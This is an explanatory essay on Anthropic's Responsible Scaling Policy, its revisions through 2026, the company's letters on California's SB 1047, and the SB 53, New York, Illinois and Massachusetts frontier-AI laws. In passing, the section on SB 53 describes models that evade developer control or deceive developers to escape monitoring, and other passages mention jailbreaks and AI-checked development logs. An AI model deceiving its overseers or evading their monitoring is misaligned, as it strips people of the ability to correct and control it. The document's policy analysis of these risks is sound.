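# Anthropic on voluntary safety policies and binding regulation of frontier AI

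## The Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for law

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and its founders told prospective investors that they had started it largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a company with such worries should still build the technology, because a careful company near the front of the industry attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals then copy the practices that attracted them. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

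Anthropic's policy work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is voluntary. The company writes the text, judges its own compliance and can change the terms. A legislature makes a binding rule, and a regulator or court can penalise a company for breaking it even if the company disagrees with it. In the United States, both Congress and the states can make such rules, but Congress can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" lets states pass stricter rules, while a federal "ceiling" stops them.

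### How the policy works

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. The dangers it was meant to address did not exist yet, and nobody knew when they would, so Anthropic made conditional promises. If a model reached a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to put a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more about the models that would need them.

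Anthropic has taken the threshold for chemical and biological weapons furthest. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic tests its models for the relevant knowledge. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had come to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The results did not prove that the risk was high either, because a model that passes a biology test may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. To test whether models could give such help, Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had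 arrived by the time such studies finished.

In such cases, Anthropic applies the safeguards without waiting for proof, and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models. The deployment safeguards were classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users type and what Claude answers, and block dangerous content. In the plan Anthropic published in October 2024, the classifier re-scores an answer while Claude is still producing it, slower systems review conversations afterwards, and a response team patches newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). For security, the plan tightened access to the model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Staff would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval to reach them.

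### The October 2024 post

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in the same month as the second version of the RSP, urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months because the window for preventing the risks in advance was "closing fast".

Much of the evidence was rapid improvement in test scores. On SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems, the best cited score had risen from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, which consists of expert-level science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Both tests measure general skill. More directly relevant to danger, the UK AI Safety Institute had found that several models answered some science questions about as well as people with PhDs, and Anthropic's own testers had found that models could help with a broad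 range of offensive hacking tasks. The company conceded that a frontier model still gave only a relatively small advantage over existing software and the internet, so the deadline depended on extrapolation.

The extrapolation held up for hacking, at least. In June 2026, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proof that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. Federal lawmakers did not keep to the eighteen-month timetable. Two months before it ran out, Anthropic wrote that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

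Anthropic mainly argued in its 2024 post that policies like the RSP could serve as a "prototype" for regulation but could not replace it. It thought its year of experience showed that a company could follow such a policy and stay competitive. But it said voluntary policies were not enough, because outsiders could not verify whether a company was following its policy or what its tests had found. A company could also declare very weak practices and then follow them.

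From this Anthropic derived three things that a law should contain. The first was transparency. Companies should have to publish an RSP-like policy and a risk evaluation of each new generation of models, with some mechanism for checking that the statements were accurate. The second was an incentive to adopt policies that actually work, since publication alone would not stop a company from adopting a weak one. The post was much vaguer about how to create this incentive. Regulators might list the threats that a policy must address and leave the details to companies, set standards for the policies themselves, or compare the policies and hold companies with weaker ones to account. Anthropic said it was uncertain which mechanism was best, and it named no penalty. That is a large gap, because without the incentive the law would only be a publishing requirement.

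The last element was simplicity. Anthropic feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the cause of preventing catastrophes, and it wanted a large reduction in risk for a small compliance cost. It also wanted the rules to apply to models rather than particular uses. A product like Claude can write code or summarise documents and might also help with an attack, so a list of regulated uses would always be incomplete. Models are also easier for a government to track, because building one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

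Anthropic preferred that Congress pass the law. A federal statute would be uniform, could draw on federal expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the American position in talks with other countries. But the company doubted that Congress would act in time, so it proposed to pursue several approaches at once, with state law as a fallback. California had just tried to pass SB 1047. Anthropic said it was positive about the bill overall, but the bill had failed to win enough support. The post also noted briefly that federal regulation could preempt state regulation.

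### Why Anthropic wanted flexible rules

Throughout the post Anthropic insisted that any mechanism be flexible, and it has cited its own policy as evidence for this ever since. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements of little value are very likely to "end up consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He argued that a company can then amend its policy, but that amending a statute is much harder. He therefore thought that detailed safety law in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed its target and that transparency was the right demand at the time, though he no longer thinks it is enough.

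The 95% is best read as a figure of speech, since Amodei gives no breakdown of hours or money. The company's review of its first year under the RSP is better evidence. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had replaced some placeholder tests without formally amending the policy, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish a required safety margin. That margin was meant to ensure that a warning came while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold. The company concluded that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. A statute requiring the same margin would therefore have obliged every developer to certify something that none of them could measure.

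The review can also be read less favorably, as showing Anthropic relaxing a rule it had found inconvenient. After missing a three-month testing interval by three days, the company changed the interval to six months. It explained that the short cycle had produced rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026. The table sorts the main changes by direction. It draws on the changelog in Anthropic's July 2026 text and, for version 3.0, on GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission.

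| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First thresholds and safeguards; a pause in training if safeguards fall behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert input | Testing interval doubled to six months; ability to self-replicate now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards; fewer prescribed test methods |
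| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; public safety roadmap; outside review in some cases | Promise to pause unilaterally; some security standards now only recommendations to the industry |
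| 3.1, April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances | |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded threshold for novel weapons (direction unclear) | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public notice of redactions in Risk Reports | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff; narrower test for automated research |

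Over three years, Anthropic's policy came to require more reporting and explanation and fewer specific actions. The loosening mostly concerned safeguards for future models, and GovAI stressed that version 3.0 did not lower any protection already in place. The new roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of its target.

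The change to the promise to pause matters most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text as saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the 2025 version kept that sentence. Neither summary made the commitment depend on what other companies did.

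The Responsible Scaling Policy now in force makes Anthropic's promises to delay development or deployment depend on its competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, defined as those able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the situation people worry about most, in which rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

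Anthropic says it withdrew its promise to pause because a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to the least careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, as Firstpost reported, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The argument is coherent, but a promise to pause regardless of others would only ever put Anthropic at a disadvantage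 if others did not pause, and Anthropic acknowledged when it withdrew the promise that this situation had "not yet arisen".

### The first test of the new text

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. In the current version, a model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare it met if the company observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and narrowed it in July, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

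On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second a trend. The outside evaluator METR had already reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated that the company's own figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, and it thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

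Under the old text, a finding like this would have raised the question of whether Anthropic could continue training. Under the new text, it does not by itself bring a halt, but it triggers a list of company plans: comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and outside review of the resulting reports. Anthropic did pause the general release of new frontier models at the end of that month, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it presented the pause as voluntary.

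### Whether the policy ever bound anyone

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reported that many informed outsiders saw version 3.0 as a breach. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, recalled that staff had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies, and argued that the policy could have said so if it had been. An earlier LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the RSP never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

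In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee partly reconciles these complaints. The employee writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the employee also acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

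Amodei has been less apologetic. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for a series of failings, including the rewrite and the separate framework it publishes to comply with state law, which he considers weaker. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei defended both as necessary flexibility and pointed to choices that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Those choices are good evidence that Anthropic restrains itself, but they don't answer the objection that nobody else can make it do so.

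The RSP's value as a prototype for law depends heavily on who can revise the rules. Several of its detailed tests were out of date within a year or two, which is a good reason to keep such tests out of statutes. But that doesn't justify letting the regulated company decide when a rule has become unworkable, and Anthropic now accepts something close to this. When it published the first versions, it hoped that other companies would imitate them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish theirs. In the 2026 text, Anthropic goes further, saying that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which companies must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good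 enough.

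## The 2024 California bill SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made RSP-like plans mandatory and given the state power over their contents. Anthropic at first declined to support the bill and proposed a long list of changes. After legislators made some of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

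### The bill as introduced

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train in 2024, and models of similar general ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This was the ability to help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably severe harm. In each case, the harm had to be much harder to cause without the model. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety, which Anthropic could not reliably do under its own RSP.

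A developer that could rule out the danger had to certify this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to promptly shut down every copy it controlled, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for an RSP-like plan. The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, name the tests and results that would show the model was safe, and meet any further criteria set by a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training.

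The division would also have written safety standards, reviewed developers' yearly certificates, charged fees and advised the attorney general on violations. The attorney general would have had to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe someone was breaking the law. A court could then have fined a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill did not make these fines depend on actual damage, so the state could have punished inadequate safety practices before anyone was hurt, which is called pre-harm enforcement.

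Legislators revised the bill several times before the summer. They limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A California State Assembly committee also proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2028 and a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the new division.

### The "support if amended" letter

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood. It promised to support the bill if the committee made all the amendments Anthropic proposed, and said that it "may or may not" do so if the committee made only some. It backed what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It also thought the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on its own.

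Anthropic argued against pre-harm enforcement from its experience with the RSP. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting that policy, and applying it to a first product launch still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a state agency that had never built a frontier model was quite likely to be wrong about which precautions worked, and companies would then have to follow its mistakes. It therefore wanted the state to require a published plan but let each developer decide the contents. Under this proposal, the state could step in before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

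Anthropic relied on liability for everything else. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid and caused $600 million of damage, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the plan had materially contributed to the attack, the developer would share liability with the criminals. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack planned on a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

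Wiener's original February bill already required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people, and one of the factors was how a developer's plan compared with those of similar companies. Anthropic wanted to write this kind of test into the statute itself and remove most of the enforcement around it.

The liability approach has an advantage while little is known about which safeguards work. A regulator that cannot tell good safeguards from bad ones will punish the wrong companies, whereas a developer that expects to pay for a disaster can use what it knows and change its plan as it learns. But the approach depends on the developer taking the possibility of disaster seriously. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". A mass-casualty attack would mostly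 harm other people, and the damages could easily exceed what the company could pay, so sceptical companies are the ones that most need a rule enforced in advance.

### What the Legislature adopted

Wiener accepted several of the proposals in August. He told TechCrunch that they were "very reasonable" and that he believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill the Legislature passed (California Legislature, 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047*).

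| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Main fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek a court order over any violation | Partly adopted |
| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Included, along with how well the developer followed its plan and how the plan compares with rivals' | Adopted |
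| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; some powers move to the Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Section removed | Adopted |
| Drop references to perjury | Removed; a senior officer still signs a yearly compliance statement | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept | Refused |
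| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors' staff | Broad protection, including for contractors | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of harm | Kept for "other grave harms" of comparable severity | Refused |

Anthropic therefore got much of what it wanted on fines and liability but little on the administrative details. The changes also weakened some enforcement powers but strengthened others. In the February text, a court could fine a developer before any harm, but could issue an injunction or order a model's deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill roughly reversed this by restricting fines, which became a percentage of the computing cost alone, and putting no such condition on injunctions. It also banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.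 On a plain reading, the attorney general could have asked a court to block such a release in advance.

The final bill was also stricter on audits. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed.

### The letter to the governor

Amodei signed Anthropic's second letter, which went to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21. Anthropic described the bill as about halfway between the earlier version and the version Anthropic wanted. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was "not certain of this". Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in the letter.

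Among the bill's benefits, Amodei expressed the fewest reservations about honesty. Several leading companies already had safety plans, but others had none or were vague about them, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He also expected the liability rules to make companies write better plans and invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models. He thought companies like his could manage the cost of compliance. He warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

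Amodei's main remaining worry was the audits. The Government Operations Agency could give only non-binding advice on safety plans, but it could set binding rules for the auditors who would check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He feared the agency might end up dictating safety plans through them. He also saw a risk of overreach in the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and he repeated the earlier complaints about cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers. He considered all of this manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

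Amodei rejected prescriptive rules for the time being, but wrote that they might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices, as they do for aircraft and cars. Anthropic called for mandatory testing in June 2026, a little under two years later.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate passed it the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model,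 regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

The point about small models had some merit. The final bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing threshold from 2027 but kept the $100 million cost test, so the agency could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The complaint about settings is weaker for catastrophic risks, since someone planning an attack could use an ordinary chatbot, as Anthropic recognised in its October post.

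Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts for help. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, drew on the recommendations of the group Newsom convened.

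### The dispute over Anthropic's role

Anthropic's July letter angered part of the AI safety community. The company had long justified building frontier models partly by the influence this would give it over policy, and critics now saw it using that influence to weaken a safety bill. They were right that the amendments took power away from the state, but the bill's sponsors still thought the amended version was worth passing. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill and who later criticised the RSP rewrite, called the vetoed version an "urgent and common sense safety bill" in a California State Senate press release.

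Industry opponents thought even the amended bill was too strict. *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Waters, 2024) lists OpenAI, Meta, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among them. They argued that the bill's thresholds and liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, asked how a company could shut down a model that anyone can download, and warned that the bill might freeze open models at their 2024 level. The final text partly addressed the shutdown concern by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, though it still required developers to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models. Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. After the August amendments, House Science Committee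 Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill was built.

Amodei gave his own account in early December 2026, in a long post on X replying to a critic of Anthropic's record. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies disliked the bill far more than most legislation. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. He was fairly sure that the original version never had a chance of becoming law.

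He also wrote that he had drafted most of the July letter himself, though it bears the name of Anthropic's state policy lead. By his account, he spent many hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns and studying regulation in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs and discussed them with the bill's author and staff. Anthropic then tried to soften the industry's opposition. He believes it almost succeeded, but the other companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic felt that the bill would no longer be worthwhile if it conceded more. He called Newsom to repeat the company's position. He recalled that one investor had made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

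The public record fits Amodei's description of the opposition. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Michigan Public (2024) adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also backed it. Musk's support complicates Amodei's rule because he owned xAI, which was training its own large models. If xAI counts as a large AI company, the bill had the kind of backing Amodei thought necessary and still failed. That would not refute Amodei, since he presented a neutral company as necessary but not sufficient.

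The veto supports both sides of the argument. If Newsom would not sign the compromise, he would hardly have signed a stricter bill that even more of the industry opposed, so Amodei is probably right about the original. But the concessions did not save the bill. Newsom's stated objections concerned the size and cost thresholds, and Anthropic had never asked the Legislature to extend the bill to smaller models. It had wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold and cover fewer models. Newsom may have had other reasons that he did not give, and he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

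Amodei's other charge is that safety advocates unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI politics in 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and making the fight so partisan on social media. This is harder to assess, because he offers it as an impression and several of the bill's strongest opponents had large commercial reasons to resist regulation anyway. They kept opposing the bill after Wiener softened it.

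Anthropic's descriptions of the bill have also changed. In August 2024 Amodei praised it for requiring safety plans while leaving the details to companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase describes Wiener's February text far better than the bill Newsom vetoed.

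## SB 53, other state transparency laws and the attempts to block them

California enacted SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. This transparency law requires developers to publish their safety policies and test results and to report incidents, but it doesn't prescribe which safeguards they must use.

### What SB 53 requires

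Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large frontier developers.

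SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document like Anthropic's RSP. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

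Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. On a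 plain reading, the oversight condition means that the definition covers a model that attacks a power grid by itself but may not cover one that a criminal directs at each step.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's most dangerous model without the company having to report it under this law.

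The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees can report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even without the report.

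Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which apply when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

This closely resembles the limited pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Anthropic had also asked for the 15-day deadline and the narrow whistleblower protection then, but did not get them. SB 53 has no equivalent, however, of the liability rule at the centre of Anthropic's 2024 proposal. A developer with a weak framework can comply with SB 53 by following that framework.

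### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, while the Legislature was still considering it. Anthropic preferred a federal law but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that the bill relied on disclosure and spared start-ups and smaller companies, which are less likely to build powerful models. It also argued that as models improve, companies might cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals, and that a common legal duty would remove that temptation.

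By then the Legislature had weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes a mid-2025 draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to develop. The final law requires no such audits. According to the committee's September analysis, the Legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and made the assessments of internal use confidential, among other changes. Anthropic's endorsement describes those assessments as confidential, so the company knew about at least that part of the weaker text.

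Anthropic named three improvements it still wanted. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, it thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. SB 53 meets the last request only in small part, because a state department will recommend new definitions every year but the Legislature has to adopt them.

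### From voluntary framework to legal duty

SB 53 turned the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal duty. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

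Anthropic created a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations rather than submitting the RSP, which it said would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The attorney general can therefore fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but that penalty does not apply to breaking the RSP. Two months later, Anthropic changed the RSP to withdraw its promise to pause.

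The company said the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, but a developer can still drop a commitment from its legal framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law also gives lawyers a motive to keep the binding document vague, because the state can punish the company for breaking any specific promise in it. Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its RSP, which is what one would expect from these incentives, whatever Anthropic intended.

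### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

Anthropic later supported stricter measures in three other states. The table draws on Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Its information on the Massachusetts bill's progress comes from Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

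| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main additions to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York: RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours to report incidents; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations; a state office that can write further rules; ownership disclosures and fees |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Law, in force from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits due from 2028 | 72 hours to report incidents; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations; yearly independent audits of compliance |
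| Massachusetts: Senate proposal | Not law; the two chambers are still negotiating | Outside evaluation of models at least every 120 days; public risk reports at least every 180 days; yearly compliance audits |

The act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. But Hochul had signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 they weakened it considerably, bringing it close to California's law. Cooley notes that the amendments removed the release ban, the audits and the act's own whistleblower section. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audit requirement disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

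The amended RAISE Act still includes two of the improvements Anthropic had wanted in California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and it lets the new office within the Department of Financial Services make rules. In June 2026, Amodei listed RAISE, SB 53 and SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported and the House passed by 110 votes to 0. Anthropic's head of state policy told the Daily Herald that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards to guide them (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation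 bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

TechNet's objection has some force, but the auditors' task is narrower than TechNet suggests. They check whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, saw this narrow scope as the main limitation. A company could promise to take four steps, take them, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

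The Massachusetts Senate proposal addresses that problem. At least every 180 days, a large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, including any internal model materially more capable than those it has released. The report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion similar to the developer's. Outside evaluators would then independently assess each type of risk and how far the models can automate AI research. They would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would say publicly where they disagreed with the company. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what they found.

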